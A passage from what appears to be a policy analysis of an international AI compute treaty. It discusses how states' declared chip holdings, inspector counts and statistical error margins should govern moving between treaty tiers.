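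A high declaration is much better evidence than a low one, even allowing for mistakes. If 2% of the states below the threshold declare too much by accident, for instance by counting rented chips twice, and 40% of those above still hide it, a state with a high declaration has a 97% chance of being above the threshold. The treaty body can therefore move the state first and check for clerical errors afterwards. A state with a low declaration should get only a provisional place in the lower tier until the review ends.

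A high declaration shows only that the state has at least that many chips. If the treaty had a third tier starting at 500,000, a state with 600,000 could declare 120,000 and still avoid the heaviest duties.

The reasoning fails when a state wants to be in the upper tier. The state with 94,000 H100-equivalents, for example, might claim 101,000 to gain votes or chips. Governments would also have reason to overstate their holdings now if they expected a second compute treaty to limit each state to a share of what it held under the first, much as the HFC limits depend on past use. Others might exaggerate to impress investors or frighten a rival.

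It also fails when the figure doesn't really come from the state. State M's declaration might be a list from a foreign cloud company, or a total that the rounding rule has raised to 112,500. Neither is an admission by State M, so reviewers should check the figure before imposing duties that State M's small office would find hard to carry out.

The parties could handle most of these cases by using two figures. A state's declared total would determine its duties at once, while its votes, chip access and any later cap would depend on what inspectors had counted. The state that claimed 101,000 would get inspectors immediately, and they would find 94,000 before it gained any votes or chip access. This would not stop a government that wanted only publicity, which it would get on the day of the declaration.

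### Moving back down

A state that wants to leave the upper tier has the same motive to understate its figures as one that wants to stay out of it. It should therefore have to prove its lower figures, whereas a state can move up on its declaration alone.

A gap between the two lines would also stop states from switching back and forth. If a state holds exactly 100,000 and the reviewers' standard error is 5%, random error puts its adjusted figure in the upper tier in about half of all years. If the state could move down only on an estimate below 92,400, the chance of a wrong move down in any year would be about 6%. Requiring two such estimates in a row would cut that chance to about 0.4%, assuming the errors in the two years were independent.

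This disadvantages states whose chip stocks really have shrunk. A state that sold chips and now holds 95,000 would get an estimate below 92,400 in only about 29% of years, so it could wait a long time to move down. It should be able to request a full count, which would nearly always put it below 98,400, the lower line when the standard error is 1%. If State M's cloud company shipped the whole campus abroad and the importing state confirmed the serial numbers, State M could move down within weeks.

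Kyoto similarly let a state that had lost its trading rights apply to regain them, either through the reviewers or directly to the enforcement branch. If the reviewers reported that the problem was gone, the branch had to restore the rights unless it still saw a problem itself.

States that move down a tier because the parties have raised the threshold don't need to prove anything. If the threshold rose from 100,000 to 250,000, a 5% error in State A's 101,000 could not put it above the new threshold, so it could leave the upper tier on the day the change took effect. It would first have to serve whatever remained of its 13 months for the omitted site.
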